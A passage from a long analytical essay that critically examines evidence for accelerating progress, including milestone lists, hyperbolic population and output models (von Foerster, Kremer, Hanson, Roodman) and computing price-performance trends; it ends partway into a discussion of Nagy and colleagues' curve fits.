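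### Panov, Korotayev and the hyperbola

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list at about the same time as Modis, and neither knew of the other's work. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared the two lists and found no sources in common. Panov worked mainly from Russian scholarship. His list has 20 events, while the version of Modis's list that Korotayev used has 27, and the two match poorly between 400 million and 150,000 years ago.

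Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history mathematically, followed Panov in dividing one year by each gap, which gives a rate of milestones per year. He then searched for the curve and the limiting date that fitted best. For Modis's list, with t as the calendar year, the result was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Panov's list gave almost the same formula, with a constant of 1.886 and a limit in 2027. Under the first formula, the wait for the next milestone is about half the time left until 2029, so milestones came roughly once per millennium around the year 30 and once per century around 1830. Korotayev expects the pace of change to begin slowing after the late 2020s, not to become infinite.

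Korotayev was impressed that two such different lists agreed so closely, and that both fits had an R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match. But the milestones' ages range from 50 years to ten billion, and large errors are hard to see on that scale. In Modis's list, the gap between one milestone and the next ranges from a third to nine-tenths of the earlier milestone's age. Fractions picked at random from that range would still give an R² above 0.99.

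The limiting date depends on only a few recent milestones. Moving the date from 2000 to 2030 lengthens the expected gap after 1950 by 60%, but the gap after the invention of agriculture by only 0.3%. In *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, Korotayev (2017) also gives 2004 as the limiting date of a "Panov–Diakonov singularity".

The starting point of a list also matters. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that cosmic development slowed for the first few billion years after the Big Bang. Kurzweil's first epoch fits this pattern. Atoms formed a few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang, molecules a few million years later, and life billions of years after that. Because these gaps grow longer, a list that included all the early steps would not start on the straight line.

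### A steady history on the same chart

A straight line can appear without acceleration. Suppose, for example, that one important event has happened every ten years for the last 5,120 years. A compiler remembers events less well the older they are, and therefore lists only one event each time the age doubles.

| Listed event (years ago) | Years until the next listed event | Events that actually happened in that time |
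|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 2,560 | 256 |
| 2,560 | 1,280 | 128 |
| 1,280 | 640 | 64 |
| 640 | 320 | 32 |
| 320 | 160 | 16 |
| 160 | 80 | 8 |
| 80 | 40 | 4 |
| 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 |

If a compiler keeps one event per doubling of age from a history that did not speed up, the gap after each event is half that event's age, and the points form a straight line with the same slope as Kurzweil's. Korotayev's method then gives a rate of 2 divided by the number of years before the present, which is nearly his formula for the real lists. By Modis's definition, each milestone adds twice as much complexity as the one before. Keeping more events per doubling would raise the constant above 2 and leave the line equally straight.

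The axes also restrict where points can fall. The next event can't come later than today, so the gap between an event and the next one can't be longer than the event's age. The area above the diagonal where gap equals age therefore stays empty whatever happened in history.

A list can include fewer events from the distant past for reasons other than forgetting. Older remains are harder to find and to date. Even a compiler with a complete record of the steady events would produce the list in the table by sorting them into buckets that double in width and taking one date from each. Modis's buckets widened in much the same way.

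The choice of subject has a similar effect. One of Modis's lists has 14 human ancestors and relatives from the last 4.4 million years, while another has 18 events for the whole history of life. People write books about human evolution because it is their own history. Modis's scaling corrects for differences in length between lists of the same period, but not for the extra attention people give to their own lineage.

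Sagan's list shows how much the format can affect the spacing of milestones. He compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, so a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. His events are mostly about 40 million years apart from 570 million to 82 million years ago, and about 500 years apart in the last 5,000 years. Each stretch on its own looks like steady change because, as Modis noticed, Sagan seems to have filled the calendar slot by slot.

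By 2012, Modis was asking whether the acceleration was an illusion. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important a milestone as the Internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He wrote that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the apparent acceleration.

Steady change throughout human history is still implausible. Stone tools changed little for hundreds of thousands of years, and it is hard to believe that their makers invented things at the twentieth-century rate and that every trace has vanished. But this evidence comes from archaeology. The chart's slope can't provide it, because the slope would be much the same whether change accelerated or stayed steady while more of the older record was lost.

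### Why the singularity always looks near

Kurzweil's chart stops about 30 years before he published it. In *The Singularity*, a blog post for the *Washington Monthly*, Kevin Drum (2005) extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should already have been arriving about a week apart. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that computers would become truly intelligent. He objected only to the chart, which implied that the singularity was due immediately rather than in 40 years.

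The technology writer Kevin Kelly took this further in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), arguing that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. Using Modis's dates, Franklin's line would have been about as straight as Kurzweil's. Counting back from 1800 instead of 2000 barely moves the points for agriculture and everything before it. The gap to the next milestone is 45% of the milestone's age for classical Greece and the Buddha, 73% for the invention of zero, and 93% for the Renaissance. On the chart that counts back from 2000, the last gap is 90%.

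Kelly also points out that a plain exponential on ordinary axes seems to shoot upwards near whatever date the graph ends. This is true but doesn't apply to the chart, because a plain exponential is not a straight line on two logarithmic axes. The line on the chart is a hyperbola. If its limit were really 2029, an observer in 1800 with complete data would have seen the gaps level off at around 110 years instead of shrinking towards zero. Kelly's argument therefore undermines the chart as evidence for a date, but doesn't prove that no such date exists.

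Kurzweil replied that Drum's extension was "utterly invalid". A logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show the future, or even today, because zero has no logarithm. He would extend a trend only on a linear time axis, and only after checking that new paradigms can keep it going. He wrote that the milestone chart shows only that paradigm shifts have accelerated in the past. He pointed to another chart in his book for extending the trend. It shows how long technologies such as the telephone, television and mobile phones took to reach mass use.

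Kurzweil is right about the axis, but his reply means that the "Countdown to Singularity" chart can't be used to date a singularity. Korotayev avoids this problem by treating the limit as an unknown and solving for it, though his formula goes to infinity, unlike Kurzweil's singularity. The chart of adoption times has a suitable axis, but it measures how fast products spread rather than how often fundamentally new ones appear.

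Kelly has since narrowed his claim. In a 2026 discussion of the essay on his Substack, a reader objected that the argument works for smooth exponentials but not for phase transitions, in which gradual change suddenly produces a new kind of organization. Kelly agreed and wrote that such a transition could come "any day now".

### Choosing events without hindsight

A better list would start from a rule for what counts as a milestone, written down before anyone looks at the dates. The rule would have to work equally well for any century. It might count every new practice that a tenth of living people took up within some fixed share of a lifetime. "Transformative" is too vague a criterion, because people judge whether an event was transformative by what came later. Only two of Modis's thirteen lists, his own and one by the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, were direct answers to the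 question of which events mattered most. Modis left out Boyer's last milestone, the disappearance of humans, as futuristic.

A researcher could test for recency bias directly by collecting general histories from 1800, 1900 and 2000 and comparing the share of events in each that come from the preceding 50 years. If the shares are similar, the crowding near the present probably comes mostly from the compiler's position in time. If the share rises steeply, real acceleration becomes more likely. The researcher could also measure how quickly events fade by checking how many milestones in the 1900 histories still appear in those from 2000.

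The list would also need to include events that did not lead to the present, such as extinct lineages, abandoned inventions and the achievements of collapsed civilizations. Its compilers would have to count events over equal intervals of time and correct for the poorer survival of older evidence.

Forecasts need the same rule, and it has to be fixed in advance. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis notes that the exponential trend implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. Someone who counts the smartphone as a milestone could disagree. Records of population and economic output avoid the need to choose events, although for most of history they are also estimates.

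## Population and output over thousands of years

Historians and economists have estimated how many people were alive, and roughly how much they produced, as far back as the Stone Age. For most of history, better technology mainly allowed the world to feed more people, so population is a rough measure of technology. Population rose from about four million in 10,000 BC to over eight billion today, and grew much faster at the end than at the start. Researchers disagree about whether the growth rate climbed smoothly or jumped a few times.

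### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They began with fruit flies in a milk bottle, where crowding means more competition for food, so growth slows and the population follows an S-curve. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might cope better with hazards and grow faster. Von Foerster and colleagues therefore let the growth rate rise with some power of the population, and the data put that power very close to 1. A population twice as large then grows at twice the percentage rate, which is hyperbolic growth. With N as the number of people and t as the calendar year, they found

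N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero in late 2026, and N becomes infinite. At any earlier date, the next doubling of N takes about half the time left until late 2026. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

The paper's full title gives the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), explained that the day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The paper's margin was 5.5 years either way, from 2021 to 2032.

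The economist Michael Kremer compiled the actual figures up to 1990 in the table below, and the later ones are United Nations estimates. Growth is the average yearly rate over the following decade.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth in the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
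| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | | |

The formula predicted that the world would reach its present population in 2004. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts that population at around 8.3 billion. By 2020, the formula's prediction was more than three times the actual population.

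The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, but population was already ahead of the formula by then, and the formula did not catch up until the mid-1990s. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still slightly ahead of schedule at the halfway point in 1994. Anyone who compared only the totals would have noticed the end of the acceleration about 25 years late.

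*Science*, which had published the original paper, marked the anniversary with a retrospective by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Luis Rocha, who had discussed the original paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the retrospective covers the model's early successes and eventual failure. He thinks Birchenall overlooked the original paper's tongue-in-cheek tone. In Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did, and he doubted that past data could predict a system able to regulate itself.

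The paper supports Rocha's reading. Its last section calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold families to just over two children, which in 1960 meant halving the birth rate. The global birth rate has since fallen by roughly half, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. This is fair as a criticism of the equation, which has no term for such a choice, but the paper does discuss smaller families as a policy.

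### More people, more ideas

The doomsday equation describes a pattern without much of an explanation. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one by joining two older ideas. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so if each person has the same chance of inventing something, a world with twice as many people should progress twice as fast. The other idea comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so extra people reduce output per head, and population grows only until income falls back to the level at which births just replace deaths. With A as the level of technology and p as population, Kremer's simplest version is

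growth rate of A = g × p

p = constant × A^(1/(1 − α))

Here g is research productivity per person, and 1 − α is the share of output that goes to the owners of land. If that share is one third, the exponent in the second equation is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Putting the two equations together gives

growth rate of p = g/(1 − α) × p

This is almost exactly the doomsday equation, since the growth rate is proportional to the population. It applies to the world as a whole, not to single countries, because ideas spread. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use inventions from elsewhere.

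Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and so more people to begin with, had faster technological change. This second test is valuable because it does not depend on the shape of the world curve, but there were only a few such societies, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to farmers.

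Kremer argued that the long acceleration in technology needed a growing number of people. He rejected the possibility that technology sped itself up and population merely followed. For that to fit the population data, every doubling of technology would have to raise the rate of technological progress about eightfold. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, and the rate of progress had not risen by anything close to that.

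The Malthusian link also lowers the returns to research, r, needed for acceleration. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, r must exceed 1. In Kremer's model, doubling the technology multiplies both the population and the number of potential inventors by eight, so any r above one third is enough. Population growth could therefore have accelerated for thousands of years even if returns were well below what a self-improving technology would need today.

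### How rising incomes broke the loop

Kremer's simplest version assumes that population adjusts to new technology at once, but there is a limit to how fast people can have and raise children. While technology improved slowly, population could keep pace, and nearly all the gains went into feeding more people. As population grew, technology improved faster, until population growth could no longer keep up and income per person began to rise.

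Higher income at first speeds up population growth because fewer people die young, but beyond a certain level it slows it. Kremer lists several explanations from other economists: parents' time becomes more expensive as wages rise, families invest more in each child's education, and women's earnings rise relative to men's. Demographers call this shift to small families and long lives the demographic transition. When it begins, better technology no longer leads to a larger population, which breaks the feedback loop between population and ideas.

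Kremer's extended model therefore predicts both the long acceleration and its end, which results from prosperity. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate* (2026) covers an analysis that found global fertility is now likely below the replacement rate, the number of children per woman that would keep the population constant in the long run. Population is still rising because earlier growth left many people of childbearing age.

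The doomsday formula failed because research inputs stopped responding to technology. Its failure is not evidence of whether ideas had become harder to find. That change still affects future progress, because with a shrinking population, research effort can keep rising only if a larger share of people do research or machines take over part of the work.

### Hanson's growth modes

Once incomes rise, population is a poor measure of what people can do, so later researchers turned to world output. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) extended a series by the economic historian Brad De Long back to two million BC. He measured output by the number of people it could support at subsistence level.

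Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, dropped the assumption of continuous acceleration. In his model, output grows at a steady exponential rate for a very long time, then shifts to a faster one. He calls each steady period a growth mode. The figures below are from the version he prefers.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Start of dominance | Doublings of output during the mode |
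|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 so far |

Hanson's date for industry is two centuries after factories spread because he counts industry as dominant only when its contribution exceeds that of everything older. His equation allows an old and a new mode to overlap and support each other, and he estimates that industry has been taking over from farming very gradually. Farming replaced foraging more sharply, probably because the two competed for the same land and labor.

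Hanson suggests that a new mode may need an economy of a certain size before it can start. It would then grow quickly as a small sector for some time before it affects total output. His example is scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Most fast-growing sectors slow down as they approach the size of the whole economy. A new mode is a rare sector that keeps its fast growth rate and so raises the growth rate of the whole economy.

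Each mode's doubling time was about 150 to 240 times shorter than the previous mode's. If the next change is the same size, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In another version of the abstract, Hanson puts the doubling time in days. In his illustration, a new mode becomes noticeable in 2041 and, if it meets no limits, the economy grows by a larger factor within six years than it did in the previous two million years. He thought such a transition likely within a century if the pattern holds.

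The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks gives a false impression of precision. It rests on only three changes, including one from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human economy, which Hanson admits are not directly comparable. His preferred model also did worse than a simpler version, which adds four exponentials together, when he tested them using only data up to 1900. The preferred model predicted a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century and the simpler version predicted a 35-fold rise, while the actual rise was 37-fold.

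The preferred model gives a growth rate of about 5.5% in 2020, when the old and new modes contribute equally and the rate is halfway between theirs. World growth in the years before the pandemic was closer to 3%. The six-year doubling time for industry is therefore still an extrapolation, and the forecast of a doubling in weeks starts from it.

Hanson also fitted a hyperbola to the same data. It went to infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for his growth modes. But the growth modes should fit more closely, because they have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three.

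### Roodman's random shocks

David Roodman's 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, returned to continuous acceleration but changed how the model treats accidents of history. Ordinary curve fitting treats a plague as a temporary deviation, with population back on the curve at the next date. In Kremer's table, world population was 360 million in both 1200 and 1300 and 350 million in 1400, after the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. The people who died had no more children, so there is no reason to expect a quick return to the old path.

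In Roodman's stochastic model, output grows at every moment by a random amount plus a systematic amount that can rise more than proportionally with the size of the economy. Each random shock changes the base for later growth. The model therefore gives a probability distribution for each observation, given the one before, so Roodman could calculate how unusual each period of history was. He could also run the process forward many times to see how often output explodes and when.

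When Roodman fits the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, half of the simulated futures reach infinite output by 2047. He takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable over long periods and as a reason not to dismiss the possibility of another burst of growth, though he does not expect output to become infinite.

The projection assumes that the rule linking size to growth still holds, although the demographic transition has removed its best-understood cause. Roodman acknowledged that recent growth has been slower than the long-run pattern suggests. He replied that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, and that nobody can be sure whether this one is different. That is a reason to keep open the possibility that growth will accelerate again, but it gives little support to any particular date. If growth stays steady,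 each new decade of data will move the projected date later.

### How much the early data can show

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenged this line of work in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that much of the early data is guesswork, and that a few distinct jumps fit the evidence roughly as well as a smooth hyperbola.

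The series also share sources, so they are not fully independent. Kremer took his populations between 10,000 BC and 1900 from one atlas, published by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones in 1978. De Long used Kremer's figures, and Hanson used De Long's. Angus Maddison's widely used history of the world economy also draws heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Before the nineteenth century, the output figures add little information to the population figures, because De Long calculated income per head from the rate of population growth.

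Where sources disagree, the gaps are large. For the year 1, the doomsday formula gives about 95 million people, while Kremer's table gives 170 million. Both papers reported a close fit to their own data.

Kremer defended his use of McEvedy and Jones's atlas. He argued that if an estimate for one date is too low by chance, growth up to the next date will look too fast, so small populations will seem to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what his model predicts. He also noted that McEvedy and Jones seemed to think of population as rising after a great change, such as the arrival of agriculture, and then levelling off, so their guesses should not favor continuous acceleration. This is a good answer for Kremer's purposes, but if the atlas is biased towards steps, that bias may also have helped Hanson find them.

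Kremer's table is still the best place to see the disagreement. These are the average growth rates it implies:

| Period | Population at the start (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 4 | 0.01% | 7,400 |
| 4000 BC–AD 1 | 7 | 0.08% | 870 |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% | 1,560 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% | 730 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 | 0.21% | 330 |
| 1750–1900 | 720 | 0.54% | 130 |
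| 1900–1950 | 1,625 | 0.87% | 80 |
| 1950–1990 | 2,516 | 1.88% | 37 |

Between 4000 BC and 1500, population rose about 60-fold. Under Kremer's model, the growth rate should also have risen 60-fold, but it shows no clear trend. Population in 1000–1500 was more than thirty times as large as in 4000–3000 BC but grew less than one and a half times as fast. A single farming mode, with population growing steadily and doubling about every 900 years, fits these 5,500 years better than a hyperbola does.

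The centuries after 1500 are harder to explain with Hanson's growth modes. The growth rate had more than doubled by 1750, before factories could have had much effect, and it kept rising for another two centuries. Hanson can match this only by spreading the transition to industry over a very long time, which makes it look much like continuous acceleration.

Kremer's good overall fit depends mostly on the last few centuries, because growth rates of 0.04% and 0.09% are almost the same point on a graph that runs up to 2%. When he gave longer periods more weight, his line explained 62% of the variation instead of 92%, though its slope hardly changed.

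Fitting any part of a true hyperbola should also give about the same date for when the curve reaches infinity, but the dates in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* are centuries apart. Data from the years 0 to 500 put the date somewhere between 1700 and 2000, data from 500 to 1000 put it around 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 put it in the late twentieth century.

Roodman built chance into his model because, as he has pointed out, any curve will fit the data if the analyst doesn't specify how the errors behave. But he has also conceded that, with data this poor, the equations may offer no more insight than a verbal argument. The records are good enough to show that growth is far faster now than it was before 1500, but not whether it accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps.

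### Why the choice matters for forecasts

If long-run growth follows a smooth hyperbola, the steady growth of the past century is an exception. On this view, it occurred because the demographic transition broke the loop between output and population, and anything that restored the loop would make growth accelerate again. In Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Tom Davidson describes one way this could happen. If machines could do people's work, an economy could use its output to build more workers, and growth would accelerate even if families stayed small. A forecaster who accepts the hyperbola would then try to estimate when machines could do this, and could use the historical curve to estimate how strongly growth would respond.

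If history moved in jumps, steady growth is normal between them, and a curve fitted to the past can't predict when the next jump will come. Holden Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that this reading raises the question of whether the economy could move to another, still faster mode. That depends on whether some new way of producing things exists and can spread, and past growth rates contain little information about that. A forecaster would do better to watch for a small sector that grows far faster than the economy and does not slow down as it gets bigger.

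Even the estimated frequency of jumps depends on how a forecaster measures time. Farming and industry are two jumps in about 12,000 years, which suggests a chance of under 2% per century. Hanson uses the same two jumps but measures time in doublings of output. Foraging lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6, and industry has already lasted more than nine, so by this count the next jump is overdue.

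The hyperbolic reading also supports accelerating returns more strongly than the growth-modes reading does. If growth was hyperbolic, each advance sped up later ones for thousands of years, mainly by increasing the population. If growth came in separate modes, this happened only during the rare transitions between them, and thousands of years of farming inventions left the growth rate about the same. Davidson's more cautious argument doesn't depend on either reading. Growth has sped up greatly in the past for reasons economists don't fully understand, so a forecaster who trusts none of the models should still give some probability to another acceleration.

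## Performance records of particular technologies

Engineers' records of machines' cost and speed are far more reliable than estimates of how many people lived in the year 1000. They also use roughly the same unit for decades, unlike lists of milestones. If technology makes further progress easier, these records should show it. Kurzweil built his case on computing, one of the fastest-improving technologies on record.

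### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil calculated how many instructions per second each of the 49 machines on his chart delivered per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five paradigms.

| Paradigm | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | The machines that counted the 1890 US census |
| Relays | A British codebreaking machine of the Second World War |
| Vacuum tubes | The computer with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election |
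| Transistors | The computers behind the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | The personal computer on which he dictated his essay |

On a logarithmic axis, exponential growth is a straight line, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards as the doubling time fell from three years to one. He fitted this formula:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula gives a doubling time for price-performance of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. The growth rate doubles about every 57 years, a much slower acceleration than the ten-year doubling Kurzweil claims for paradigm shifts in general. By 2025, the formula gives a doubling time of less than 11 months, which can be tested against later data.

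The computer scientist Jim Gray wrote in his 1999 paper *What Next?* that the information industry had sustained a century of doubling by "inventing its way around each successive barrier", and that progress seemed to be accelerating.

The 49 prices include those of several early computers built as one-offs for governments, while the later computers were mass-produced. Some of the steepening after 1950 therefore probably reflects mass production rather than better design.

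An updated version of the chart appears in *transcending moores law* (2009), which points out that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars changed the long-term trend much. This adds little to the evidence against the spending term in Kurzweil's equations, because the chart could easily hide an effect of spending. In his formula, price-performance rises by more than 14 powers of ten over the century, and a complete two-year halt in the 1930s would have left it lower by a factor of only 1.6.

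### What Moore's law measures

Moore's law covers only the fifth paradigm, and it counts transistors rather than calculations. In 1965, Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975, he revised the doubling time to two years. Modis sees the longer doubling time as a hint that chips are on an S-curve.

Kurzweil's doubling time got shorter over the same decades because smaller transistors also switch faster. If the number of transistors and their speed both double in two years, computing power quadruples, which amounts to doubling every year. His one-year figure therefore depended on rising clock speeds, which have risen little since the mid-2000s because faster switching produces more heat than a chip can get rid of.

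Even the two-year figure is open to dispute. Tuomi reviewed the evidence for the law's many versions in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* and found that people had stretched a statement about the cheapest way to make chips into claims about processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. The economist Arnold Kling, discussing Tuomi's work, notes that the data tend to show a doubling time closer to three years than to the popular 18 months. Over 30 years, doubling every three years produces a thousandfold improvement, compared with a millionfold improvement from doubling every 18 months.

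### Adding S-curves together

In Kurzweil's charts of computer memory and communications, growth levels off as one approach reaches its limits and picks up again with the next, so the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential.

S-curves add up to an exponential only if each paradigm raises the performance ceiling by the same factor at regular intervals. If each paradigm reaches 100 times the performance of the last and a new one matures every 14 years, performance doubles every 2.1 years on average, however steep the middle of each S-curve is. The trend accelerates only if the intervals shrink or the factors grow.

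A chain of S-curves can also level off, forming a larger S-curve. If each paradigm brings half as many doublings as the one before, with gains of 100-fold, then 10-fold, then 3.2-fold and so on, the total gain never exceeds 10,000-fold.

Modis thinks small S-curves normally sit inside a larger one. His examples include the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the Italian railway network, which grew in three waves. Both had an obvious limit, since the number of stable elements and the area of Italy are finite. They show that the pattern can occur, but they are not evidence that computing is close to its own limit. Kurzweil also expects computing to level off, but only after the singularity.

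Modis and Kurzweil also draw opposite conclusions from shorter product lifetimes. Kurzweil takes shorter intervals between innovations as a sign of acceleration. In Modis's model, the small S-curves are longest and tallest near the middle of the large one and shrink as the large one nears its limit. He imagines a laborer at a computer factory who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. Modis calculates that the technology is then about 87% exhausted.

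When new generations of a technology arrive sooner, progress is accelerating if each brings as much improvement as before, but the technology may be near its limit if the gains are shrinking too.

### Modis's sevenfold limit

Modis has another argument, based on the equation for an S-curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when growth is half complete, and α is the early growth rate. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential M × e^(α(t − t₀)). When the S-curve is at a share p of its ceiling, the exponential exceeds it by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's current level. This gap is 1% when p is 1%, 15% when p is 13%, and 100% when p is 50%.

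Modis considers a 15% gap between a trend and its exponential impossible to overlook. A trend that has only just begun to fall visibly below its exponential is therefore at about 13% of its ceiling and has roughly sevenfold growth left. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis adds a lower bound of 10% of the ceiling, arguing that a process that has completed less than a tenth of its growth can't have much effect on society, just as a seedling less than a tenth of the tree's final height is still vulnerable to rabbits. Any trend that looks explosive today would then have a factor of seven to ten left to grow, far too little for a singularity.

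The 13% follows from the equation, but the 10% rests only on an analogy. Without the 10%, a trend that has not yet started to bend could be a millionth of the way to its ceiling. Computing is a good counterexample, because chips clearly mattered to society by 2016, and Nvidia's GB300 now delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did that year, according to Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*.

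Modis also put dates and levels on several ceilings in 2012, and most of them have done badly:

- **Transistors:** he allowed at most an eightfold rise in the number on a processor, ending by the late 2020s. Intel's largest processor of 2012 had 3.1 billion, so the limit was about 25 billion. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion on a single piece of silicon.
- **Internet users:** he expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% within ten years. Even with everyone in those two places online, that would have meant about 40% of the world. The actual share in 2022 was about two-thirds.
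- **Windows:** he placed Windows XP at the middle of Microsoft's large S-curve, with shorter and shorter gaps between later versions. Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had.

Modis's best illustration was US oil. Cumulative production had closely followed an S-curve for 150 years, which implied that annual output would keep falling. Output did fall for decades after 1970, but hydraulic fracturing pushed it to a new record in 2018. The S-curve had described conventional drilling correctly, and fracturing started a new S-curve, as Kurzweil would expect.

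One of Modis's forecasts did work. He fitted an S-curve to US AIDS deaths up to 1988 and predicted that they would level off at 2.3% of all deaths, which they did by about 1995. But AIDS already caused nearly 1% of deaths by 1988, so the data he used included a large part of the rise.

### Can early data reveal a ceiling?

While growth is still close to exponential, no one can work out the ceiling from the curve alone. The early part of an S-curve depends on the growth rate α and the product M × e^(−αt₀), so a higher ceiling M combined with a later midpoint t₀ can leave the early part almost unchanged. For a technology that doubles every two years, a ceiling a thousand times higher with a midpoint 20 years later fits the early data just as well.

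Real data are also too noisy for Modis's 15% test. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) measured how far yearly price changes stray from their average. The typical deviation is about 24% for transistors and 38% for memory chips, so a 15% gap is smaller than an ordinary year's fluctuation for either.

Modis fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, which he acknowledges could be off by up to 75% either way. Even the bottom of that range is about 50 times today's population. Yet his S-curve for the twentieth century alone levels off during this century. His error range leaves out the largest source of error, which is the possibility that population won't follow a single S-curve to the end.

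Engineers can sometimes estimate a technology's performance ceiling from physics rather than from a fitted curve. The need to hold a vacuum, for example, is a better guide to the limits of a vacuum tube than any fitted curve, but such estimates apply to only one design. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, cite a study of the optical equipment that prints circuits on chips, in which an apparent levelling-off in performance did not last. They also cite the business scholar Clayton Christensen's finding that component performance levelled off at particular firms rather than across the industry. They conclude that S-curves do not fit long records of the best available performance.

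### Signs of a successor

If forecasters can't determine a technology's limit from its performance curve, they could look for the next paradigm instead. Kurzweil's reasons for expecting one suggest two signs: research on possible replacements, and a successor already on sale in a small market, as transistors were.

Active research on a possible successor technology is weak evidence that it will succeed, because most candidates fail. In 2001, Kurzweil listed carbon nanotubes, three-dimensional silicon, and optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing as possible successors. In a talk published by Edge, he expected chips to become three-dimensional within 10 to 15 years and said that molecular computing would arrive in plenty of time. Manufacturers now stack memory in many layers, but most processors are still largely flat silicon, and none of the other candidates has replaced them.

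Sales in a small market are better evidence. Video-game players bought graphics processors for years before AI developers adopted them. These processors are still integrated circuits, so Kurzweil would not count them as a new paradigm, but they helped computing for AI keep improving after clock speeds stalled.

Given price records for both an old technology and its challenger, a forecaster can calculate the odds that the challenger will be cheaper by any given date. Farmer and Lafond compare solar panels, whose price has fallen by about 10% a year, with an imaginary rival that starts at a third of solar's price and stays there. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years. The method needs a price history, which transistors had before they replaced vacuum tubes but nanotube computers lacked in 2001. An observer may therefore foresee one replacement a few years ahead, but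 price records provide no evidence about the next one, and Kurzweil's law needs an unbroken series of replacements.

### Was progress in computing faster than exponential?

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) provides the best statistical support for Kurzweil's upward curve. It used data that MIT researchers Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had collected on how well people could store, transmit and process information. Each task had two series, one measuring performance and the other performance relative to cost. Five of the six series began in the nineteenth century, with technologies such as punch cards and mechanical calculators. The series included only record-breaking points, so a missing or mediocre machine did not affect them.

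Nagy and colleagues fitted a family of curves in which one number, λ, sets the shape:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

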